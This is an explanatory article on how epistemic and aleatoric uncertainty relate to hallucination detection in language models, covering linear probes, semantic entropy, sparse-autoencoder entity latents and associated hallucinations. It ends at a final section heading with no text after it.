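# Epistemic Uncertainty in Interpretability Methods and Its Limits for Hallucination Detection

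## What is epistemic uncertainty, and whose uncertainty is at stake?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers call a fluent output that is false or unsupported a hallucination. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines one kind, confabulation, as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes name the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar but incorrect one, even though the instructions are identical. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data is also wrong, but it makes the same error every time. A reader who sees only one answer cannot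 tell these failures apart. Most experiments on the subject use short factual questions with a reference answer and count any wrong answer as a hallucination.

A hallucination detector is any method that outputs a score for how likely an answer is to be wrong. Many detectors work from the model's internals. Each layer of a language model computes a long vector of numbers for each token, which researchers call a hidden state or activation. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that predicts some property from such vectors. The simplest kind multiplies the hidden state h by a vector of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

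score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe of this kind as a baseline, using 400 questions from each dataset, to predict from the final hidden state whether the model had answered correctly. The training sets only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

Detectors are usually judged by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, the probe reached 0.687 and semantic entropy, the method the same researchers were proposing, reached 0.790. Semantic entropy samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups.

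Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model puts 30% on answer A in many multiple-choice questions, A turns out to be right in about 30% of them. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and adds that language models are close to calibrated, at least before fine-tuning. A detector can have a high AUROC without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. One that gives 0.51 to every error and 0.49 to every correct answer has an AUROC of 1.0 but very poor calibration. If the model errs on 30% of questions and the detector outputs 0.3 for all of them, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5.

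Neither number indicates why an answer received its score. Suppose a calibrated detector scores a hundred answers at 0.5, and fifty of them are wrong. Some of the hundred may be cases that no further evidence would settle, and others may be cases where the detector has almost no evidence.

### Two reasons for a score of one half

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variation in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. More evidence could reduce only the epistemic kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing the question of whether a coin will land on head or tail with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but they could look up the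 word in a dictionary, and no comparable source exists for the coin toss.

Language models show both kinds of uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues imagine a model that writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" with a probability of only 5% on "Finland". The lake is in Sweden and the sentence has only one correct ending, so the low probability is a warning. If the model instead writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", again with 5% on "lakes", nothing is wrong, because the other 95% may be spread over "landscapes", "cities" and other endings that are equally true. A tool that highlighted every improbable word would flag both sentences.

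The source of the uncertainty matters when an agent can decline to answer or look for more information, and a hallucination detector exists largely to prompt one or the other. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often argue that the source is irrelevant to anyone who has to act on the prediction, and they grant this for an agent that must answer at once.

Averaging predictions hides how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. If a coin's probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally plausible, the average is 1/2, the same as for a coin known to be fair. To tell the two cases apart, one has to keep the separate predictions and look at how much they vary.

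The standard way of doing so uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a certainty. Let x be the input, y the label to predict, and θ the unknown parameters of the predictor. Training leaves many values of θ plausible, some more than others. Then

H[p(y | x)] = E[ H[p(y | x, θ)] ] + I(y ; θ | x)

The term on the left is the total entropy, computed from the prediction after averaging over all plausible θ. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, computed by finding the entropy of each plausible θ's prediction and then averaging. It counts as aleatoric because, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, fixing one hypothesis removes the doubt about which hypothesis is right, leaving only the unpredictability of the outcome. The second term counts as epistemic. It is the mutual information between the label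 and the parameters, which is the average number of bits by which learning the true θ would reduce the uncertainty about y. It is zero when all plausible parameters give the same prediction. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the formal version of this decomposition to Depeweg and colleagues in 2018. For a finite set of equally plausible predictors, the expectations become plain averages, as in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026).

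If ten equally plausible detectors all assign the same answer a 0.5 probability of being a hallucination, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each detector's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the expected entropy is 1 bit, the mutual information is zero, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

Now let five of them output 0.05 and the other five 0.95. The average is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit. But each detector taken alone is nearly sure of itself. The entropy of a 0.05 prediction is

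−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

and by symmetry the entropy of a 0.95 prediction is the same. The expected entropy is therefore about 0.29 bits, which leaves about 0.71 bits of mutual information. Most of the uncertainty here is about which five detectors to believe, and someone who found that out would have settled most of the question. A user who sees only the averaged score of 0.5 cannot distinguish this case from the one in which all ten agree. Semantic entropy, too, is a single total, and Farquhar and colleagues state openly that they do not separate the two kinds.

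### The language model and the detector on top of it

In the formula, θ can stand for the parameters of the language model, in which case y is the next token or the answer, or for the weights of the probe, in which case y is the verdict "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated". The two predictors have different training data, so each can lack evidence that the other has. In *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) build their method around a similar distinction between how confident the probe is and how fuzzy a concept is to the probed model.

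A language model's epistemic uncertainty can be high while a detector's is low. Suppose a model has no information about some fact and picks one of two candidate answers at random. The model's uncertainty is epistemic because the fact has one true value, which a single document could supply. A probe that reads the hidden state before the pick can at best learn that answers from states like this one are wrong half the time. The probe's uncertainty is aleatoric because more labelled examples of the same sort would not move its output from 0.5. In other cases, a detector may have good evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge and output a 0.98 probability of error. The detector's epistemic uncertainty is then low because it has correctly detected that the model's is high.

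Four cases cover most of what can lie behind an uninformative or misleading score.

| Case | Where the uncertainty lies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen fact | In the language model: the fact was absent from its training data | "Who came second in the 2011 Tarnby allotment show?" The results hung on a noticeboard and never reached the web. |
| Unrecalled fact | In the language model: the fact was in its training data, but the model does not produce it | The training data include an article that names Ilse Marrow as designer of the Velden footbridge. To the question "What did Ilse Marrow design?" the model answers with another bridge. |
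| Unfamiliar input | In the detector: the activations are unlike those in its training data, whatever the model knows | The detector's training data hold only English trivia. A user asks in Portuguese about parking permits, and the model answers correctly. |
| Question with several right answers | In the question: more evidence does not single out one answer | "Name a town on the Danube." |

These cases have different remedies. A document can supply a fact the model has never seen. If the model has seen the fact but fails to recall it, rewording the question or giving the model time to reason may help. When an input is unfamiliar to the detector, the detector needs new labelled examples. The Danube question needs no remedy as long as the grader accepts more than one town. The cases can also overlap. An obscure question in a rare language may well ask for a fact the model has never seen and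 also be unfamiliar to the detector.

Facts a model never saw in training and facts it fails to recall are the hardest pair to tell apart from the outside, since both lead to a wrong answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tried to separate them by behaviour, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the paper, a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it when given the original passage up to the answer. It knows the fact only if it also answers four standalone questions, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, yet without extra reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33%. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not know directly.

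These figures suggest that recall failures are much more common than encoding failures, at least for facts of this kind. The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to train on, so few of them are truly unseen. A model may also have seen a fact once in training and retained nothing of it. Calderon and colleagues, who did not inspect any training data, would class that as an encoding failure, but in the table it counts as an unrecalled fact.

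The phrase "never trained on" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that a fact was missing from the language model's huge training corpus, or that an input was unlike any of the detector's labelled examples, which may number only a few hundred. A fact can occur thousands of times in the model's training data and still appear in a form unlike any of the detector's examples. Detectors are also deliberately trained on questions about facts missing from the model's training data, because such questions are a good source of the labelled errors a detector needs. "Out-of-distribution", which describes data drawn from a different distribution than the training data, is ambiguous in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe performed worse on datasets other than the one used to train it. Those datasets were outside the probe's training distribution, but the result doesn't show whether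 the language model had been trained on the facts in them.

### Why the split is in dispute

Many researchers doubt that uncertainty divides cleanly into aleatoric and epistemic kinds. The main reason is that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what means are available to reduce it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that even a die roll, the textbook case of chance, would be deterministic if one could measure all the relevant physical quantities, leaving no aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about classifiers, noting that two classes that overlap when the data have one feature may separate perfectly when a second is added. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty exist only relative to a chosen setting.

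In a conversation with a chatbot, irreducible uncertainty can become reducible. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. The date depends on the country, so the uncertainty is irreducible as the question stands, but it becomes reducible once the chatbot asks which country the user means. They cite Min and colleagues, who found ambiguities of this kind in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries.

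*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves by example that more data of the same kind cannot always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Suppose there are two kinds of input, A and B, and a hidden fair coin flip J. Labels on A are coin flips independent of J, while the label on B is J itself. All training data come from A. The uncertainty about B's label is one bit, all of it mutual information with J, so it is purely epistemic by the standard formula. But more data from A will never reduce it, which would make it aleatoric by the usual definition. One labelled example from B removes it entirely. Young therefore proposes three classes instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

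The construction is artificial, and the result weakens once even a small share of the training data comes from B. Still, the construction describes the case of unfamiliar input fairly well. If the relationship between activations and errors on Portuguese permit questions is unrelated to the one on English trivia, training the detector on another ten thousand trivia labels won't improve it on permit questions.

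Researchers also disagree about the measure itself. If five of the ten detectors output 0 and five output 1, mutual information is at its maximum. Kirchhof and colleagues observe that researchers who instead measure epistemic uncertainty by the number of candidate models remaining would put it close to zero, because only two remain. A third group measures it by how close the input is to the training data, and could not determine it from the ten outputs alone. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question both terms of the formula and the idea that they should add up to the total. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two labels, aleatoric and epistemic, are too few for all the quantities researchers have attached to them. With finite data, the mutual-information term only estimates how much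 uncertainty would vanish in the long run, and the estimate can be poor.

In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also tend to be strongly correlated. Kirchhof and colleagues report work by Mucsányi and colleagues that found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. One of the examples is a set of image classifiers, so the correlations may not be as high for probes on language models. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two terms, and ask only that anyone who uses them define them and say what the estimate is for.

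How well disagreement among the ten probes measures epistemic uncertainty depends largely on how they were trained. Young shows that disagreement among separately trained networks can reflect the training procedure more than any lack of evidence. In one regime it shrinks to zero while real epistemic uncertainty remains, and in another it is leftover noise from the random starting weights. A linear probe is close to the first regime. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so ten probes that differ only in their random seed will be nearly identical and will agree even on an input that resembles nothing in their training data.

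## How does a detector read hallucination from a model's internal activations?

Much current work on activation-based detectors goes back to Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who trained a classifier to judge whether a statement is true from the hidden states a language model computes while reading or writing it. On test sentences, half of them true, the classifier was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), it was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, rather than a linear probe. Azaria and Mitchell used two open 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained a separate classifier on each of five layers from the 16th to the last. They trained on statements about five topics and tested on a sixth, so that the classifier could not rely on the vocabulary of one subject.

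The training statements were all affirmative, though. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that the classifier failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated statements. A truth detector should handle "Lyon is not in Spain" as well as "Lyon is in France", so the classifier had evidently learned something narrower than truth. Meanwhile, other researchers built linear classifiers, or linear probes, on the same kind of activations, and these are now the usual baseline.

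### Building a linear probe

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) used the standard six-step recipe as their baseline in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, with open Qwen3 models of three sizes.

1. Collect questions with known answers. From TriviaQA, a dataset of short trivia questions, Mrykhin and Malykh took 10,000 questions for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 17,944 for the final test.
2. Let the language model answer each question, leaving its weights as they are.
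3. Label each answer y = 1 if it is wrong and y = 0 if it is right. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer.
4. Run the question and answer through the model and store the hidden state h at one layer and one token.
5. Fit the weights w and the constant b in p = sigmoid(w · h + b), the logistic formula introduced earlier, where p is the predicted probability of error.
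6. Choose a threshold, and flag every answer whose p exceeds it.

The token in step 4 is usually the last token of either the question or the answer. Using the last token of the question gives a score before the model has written anything. To choose the layer, one fits a probe on each candidate layer and keeps the one that does best on validation questions. For Qwen3-8B, the median best layer across three datasets was layer 25 of 36.

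Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

over the training answers. A probe that outputs 0.9 for a wrong answer incurs a loss of about 0.11. The same output for a right answer costs 2.30, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights. A hidden state in a model of 7 billion parameters has roughly 4,000 numbers, and with only a few thousand examples an unpenalised probe can fit accidents of the training set.

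The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If w · h + b is 1.2 for an answer, p is about 0.77. A medical service with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold that answer, while a quiz app with a threshold of 0.8 would show it. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold because it only compares scores with one another.

With training and test questions from the same dataset, Mrykhin and Malykh obtained these AUROCs from the linear probe:

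| Dataset | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.755 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.821 | 0.776 | 0.704 |
| MedQA (multiple-choice medicine) | 0.514 | 0.700 | 0.737 |

Most of these values are well above chance but too low for unattended use. The 0.514 may arise because the smallest model mostly guesses on medical questions, in which case its right and wrong answers come from nearly the same internal states and no probe could separate them. In other cases, the plain probe misses some of what the models compute. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained a handful of extra input vectors together with the probe, the AUROC rose reliably in eight of the nine cases, including from 0.755 to 0.868 on TriviaQA with the largest model. All these figures hold only within a dataset, and linear probes lose most of their accuracy on a new one.

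Detectors usually identify hallucination better after the model has answered than from the question alone. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, tested five open models of up to 9 billion parameters on three question sets. Their linear probe, which averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens, reached AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.70 from the question alone and 0.59 to 0.80 with the answer included. They then replaced the plain average with a weighted average whose weights the probe learns, a method they call attention probing. This improved the question-only score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

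The usual label is 0 or 1, depending on whether the model's answer is wrong when it picks the most likely token at each step. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sampled several answers to each question and used the share of wrong ones as the target. If four of ten answers are wrong, for example, the target is 0.4. For the attention probe applied before generation, this change raised AUROC in 13 of the 15 combinations and left it unchanged in the other two. The share estimates how often the model errs on a question but gives no information about why it errs.

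### The mean-shift result

If a linear probe works at all, one may wonder what it picks up. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, give a simple answer. Let μ₀ be the average hidden state over factual answers and μ₁ the average over hallucinated ones. The mean shift is the difference between them:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

The dot product δ · h scores an answer using δ alone and requires no fitting beyond the two averages. Across three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.834, while a logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights reached 0.952. When Lee and colleagues removed the δ component from every hidden state, detection AUROC fell to 0.499, and they concluded that the mean shift dominates the signal.

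The drop to 0.499 is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing δ makes the two averages equal, and a logistic regression trained on two groups with the same average fits best with all its weights at zero, so the result would be near 0.5 for any dataset. Another experiment in the paper supports the claim better. A small neural network, which could have used differences that no linear probe can, scored within 0.002 of the linear probe in all nine combinations.

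The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 is also consistent with the mean-shift account. Variation along δ makes up less than 3% of the variance in the hidden states. The rest reflects topic, wording and other factors, and some of it is correlated with position along δ. A probe can adjust its weights to cancel part of that correlated variation. A classifier that uses only the two averages and an estimate of how the remaining variation is correlated scored 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap.

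These results come from prepared answers, both factual and hallucinated, which the datasets supply and the model only reads. Lee and colleagues also ran a pilot on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself. On these, the δ computed from prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, and it was almost at right angles to the δ computed from the generated answers (cosine −0.095). The 0.952 therefore measures how well a probe recognises false text that the model is given to read. It remains open whether the model's own errors also amount to a single shift of the mean, in some other direction. Probes on self-written answers, like those of Mrykhin and Malykh, mostly score much lower, although the models and datasets also differ.

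### Semantic entropy and the probes that predict it

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. It requires neither hidden states nor correctness labels. Farquhar and colleagues typically sample ten answers and group them using a second language model trained to judge entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other.

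Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.30 bits

If all ten answers had meant the same city, the entropy would have been 0, and with ten different cities it would have been log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. If the six Canberra answers came in three wordings, two of each, the entropy over exact wordings would be 2.25 bits, and almost one bit of that would come from phrasing.

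The measure responds to disagreement among answers, whatever its cause, so ten answers of "Sydney" have zero entropy even if Sydney is wrong. Farquhar warns in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Sampling also multiplies the computation for each query by five to ten. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, therefore trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from one hidden state. For each question, they stored the hidden state of one answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed the semantic entropy of those ten. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, choosing the cutoff that kept values closest to their group's average, and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer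 per query. Training requires no reference answers, so in principle any collection of questions will do.

On short answers, the probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 in the later layers. They did only slightly worse when they read the last token of the question instead of the answer. One of the highest results, on the biomedical dataset BioASQ, may be inflated because many of the questions are yes-or-no. Such questions allow few distinct meanings, so they tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues suspect that for Llama-2-7B, which is often wrong on BioASQ, a probe can reach a high AUROC just by recognising yes-or-no questions.

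To check whether the probes generally relied on such shortcuts, they gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell by nearly three quarters. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though its training data contained no such passages. This is fairly good evidence that the probe tracks the model's uncertainty rather than just the difficulty of the question.

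Kossen and colleagues then used the same probes to predict wrong answers, and compared them with accuracy probes, which are linear probes trained directly on correctness. The two kinds performed about equally when trained and tested on the same dataset. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC (where a perfect detector scores 100) ranged from 2.0 points in favour of accuracy probes to 2.8 points in favour of semantic entropy probes. On datasets the probes had not been trained on, semantic entropy probes did better in all six combinations, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Semantic entropy computed from sampled answers did better than either kind of probe.

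The researchers offer two explanations for the advantage on new data. Semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, so the model's hidden states may encode it more directly than they encode agreement with an outside answer key. Alternatively, an accuracy probe may learn facts about its dataset that don't help on other data, such as the model's weakness on one subject. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

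### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs someone to choose the property it predicts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without one. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c

Here each dⱼ is a fixed direction, aⱼ is how strongly that direction is present in h, and c is a constant vector. Researchers call the dictionary's entries latents, and say that a latent fires when its aⱼ is above zero. The dictionary has many more directions than h has dimensions. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on how many latents fire, so only a small fraction of them fire for each hidden state.

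The hope is that many latents then correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic, though separate training runs can produce different dictionaries. To find out what a latent stands for, one looks at the texts on which it fires. One can also test its effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state while the model is running:

h_new = h + α dⱼ

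If the output changes in the way the interpretation predicts, the direction probably plays some part in the computation. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so its accuracy alone is not evidence that the direction plays a part.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched existing SAEs for latents that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had each model complete statements about their attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded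 the rest.

For every latent in every layer, they then measured how often it fired on the last token of a known entity's name and how often on the last token of an unknown one's. The difference is the separation score:

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

A latent that fires on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.65 for unknown entities. The score for known entities subtracts the unknown rate from the known rate. A latent could score well by responding only to obscure films, so Ferrando and colleagues ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four entity types. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. The highest-ranked latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top latent for unknown entities fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the top latent for known entities fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

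Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents might instead be responding to improbable tokens, since the names of obscure people are hard to predict. In a large sample of web text, they found correlations of at most 0.07 between the latents' activity and token probabilities, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation.

The steering experiments used the chat versions of the models, which their developers had fine-tuned to decline some questions they cannot answer. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction, Gemma 2 2B refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, sometimes citing a lack of information. It even refused a question about a famous basketball player. Deleting the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction reduced them slightly, and in one example led the model to invent facts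 about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The SAEs came from the base model, which had no chat training, so the fine-tuning seems to have used a mechanism the base model already had.

Part of that mechanism involves attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Certain heads in later layers move attributes from the entity's name to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend less to the names of unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity latent's direction weakened their attention to known names as well, so the latent appears to suppress this transfer.

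The size of these effects warrants caution because the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states they modified, and the response was uneven. Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin without steering when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At a steering strength of 400, it responded that it could find no information about him, and at 500 it called him a professional soccer player. Effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama, where the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

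Ferrando and colleagues found another latent by comparing correct and incorrect answers from the chat version of Gemma 2B, excluding refusals. It fires on the last token before the answer. In ordinary web text, it fires on statements such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". It detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, similar to many linear probes.

#### The test on new songs

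The main experiment labeled an entity "unknown" when the model failed to give its attributes, so the label mixes facts that were missing from the training data with facts that the model saw but failed to recall. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this problem, along with the opposite error, in which a model guesses the attributes of an entity it has no information about. The country of a city, for example, is often easy to infer from the city's name. Calderon and colleagues found that recall failures are common even in frontier models, so the entities that much smaller models fail on must include many that appeared in training.

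One test came closer to unseen facts alone. Ferrando and colleagues ran the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Unknown-entity latent fires | Known-entity latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The unknown-entity latent fires much more often than the known-entity latent in all three models, as it should. But in both Gemma models it fails to fire on almost half of the songs, even though nearly all of them should be unknown. Shared titles may explain some of this, because a new song can have the same name as an old one, a possible overlap that Ferrando and colleagues mention. A more basic limit is that the test has no comparison group. To show that the latent detects absence from training, the test would also need songs that the model had seen but could not recall,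 and the latent would have to not fire on those. If it fires on them just as often, it detects failed recall, which is what the search selected it for.

### What the scores are trained to predict

Farquhar and colleagues write in a blog post that "hallucination" now covers almost every kind of error, and that there is no reason to expect a single mechanism to cause them all. The labels used to build detectors reflect this broad usage.

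A correctness probe learns to predict error, so wrong answers about the Tarnby allotment show (an unseen fact) and the Velden footbridge (an unrecalled fact) both carry the label y = 1. A semantic entropy probe predicts semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers. A model that names the same wrong bridge ten times gets the lowest possible entropy, while "Name a town on the Danube" may get a high one even though every answer is correct. The entity latents separate successful from failed recall, so Ilse Marrow, the footbridge's designer, counts as unknown if the model gets everything about her wrong, even though its training data mention her. None of these methods trains on labels for whether a fact was absent from the model's training data. Such labels are hard to obtain because most developers do not publish the data.

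All the methods except sampled semantic entropy also require access to activations, which commercial providers generally do not give to outside users. Most published tests therefore use open-weight models. Lee and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and note that their findings remain unverified for models with 400 billion or more.

A partial workaround is to run another model's answers through an open model and probe the open model's activations. Mrykhin and Malykh tested this on TriviaQA with three Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B. Probes on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, were typically the best detectors, even for answers that another model had written. Perhaps the larger model has learned more of the facts needed to identify wrong answers. If so, the score depends on what the reading model has learned and doesn't show whether the fact was in the training data of the model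 that wrote the answer.

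## Why can a false answer look like knowledge inside the model?

A detector that reads a model's activations can catch a wrong answer only if the activations behind it differ from those behind a right one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that this is true of only some hallucinations. A model that has almost no information about a person tends to make a generic guess. But if it has learned a strong, misleading association, it retrieves the wrong answer in much the same way as it would retrieve a fact.

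Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago" in the text that models train on. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is drawing on that link, and the same link would give the right answer if the question were where he taught law. (The paper's example of a correct use, that Obama studied in Chicago, is mistaken.) For "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model may answer "Portland" even though it has no information about her.

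### Measuring how much an answer depends on the name

Cheang and colleagues start from an account of factual recall by Geva and colleagues (2023), which has three steps:

1. Early layers turn the tokens of the name into hidden states that encode attributes of the person.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt, where the answer will begin.
3. The upper layers extract the attribute that the prompt asks for, such as Honolulu, and raise its probability as the next token.

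To find out how much an answer relies on this route, Cheang and colleagues run the prompt twice, the second time blocking attention to the name. Each run gives a probability distribution over the next token, P with the name and Q without it. They compare the two using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = H[(P + Q)/2] − (H[P] + H[Q])/2

Here H is entropy, and the formula is the same as the mutual-information term for two equally plausible predictors. The divergence is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing and 1 bit if the two distributions have no token in common. Suppose that only Chicago and Portland are possible answers. If blocking the name lowers the probability of Chicago from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the divergence is less than 0.01 bits.

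The real questions asked for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of a person in Wikidata, so that each had one checkable answer. Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence over all correct answers as a threshold. They call a wrong answer above the threshold an associated hallucination and any other wrong answer an unassociated one.

| Class | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
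| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About 16% of LLaMA's errors are therefore associated. The threshold is demanding because it is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it too. The "unassociated" errors range from pure guesses to errors that depend on the name almost as much as a typical correct answer does.

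### What detectors catch and what they miss

For each class of hallucination, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 hallucinated answers and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two scores that require no access to activations. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
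| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

On Mistral, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.63 for associated hallucinations and 0.92 for unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues also drew five answers to each question and scored their consistency, but this did not solve the problem either. The AUROC on LLaMA was 0.62 and 0.84, respectively.

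At a threshold of 0.5, LLaMA's last-token probe caught 87% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated hallucinations, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Removing every unassociated hallucination and nothing else would still leave 4,912 of LLaMA's answers, 29% of them wrong.

Fine-tuning the model to decline had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that led to unassociated hallucinations. It also refused 28% of those that led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it treated associated hallucinations much like facts. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, the model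 still refused only 33% of the questions that led to them.

Associated hallucinations mostly concern well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided people into three groups by Wikipedia page views, a rough proxy for how often a person appears in training data. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations, 1% were associated hallucinations and 5% were correct. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated hallucinations, 14% were associated hallucinations and 52% were correct. If users ask mainly about well-known people, a larger share of the errors they see will be associated hallucinations, which detectors miss.

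### How much of this follows from the labels?

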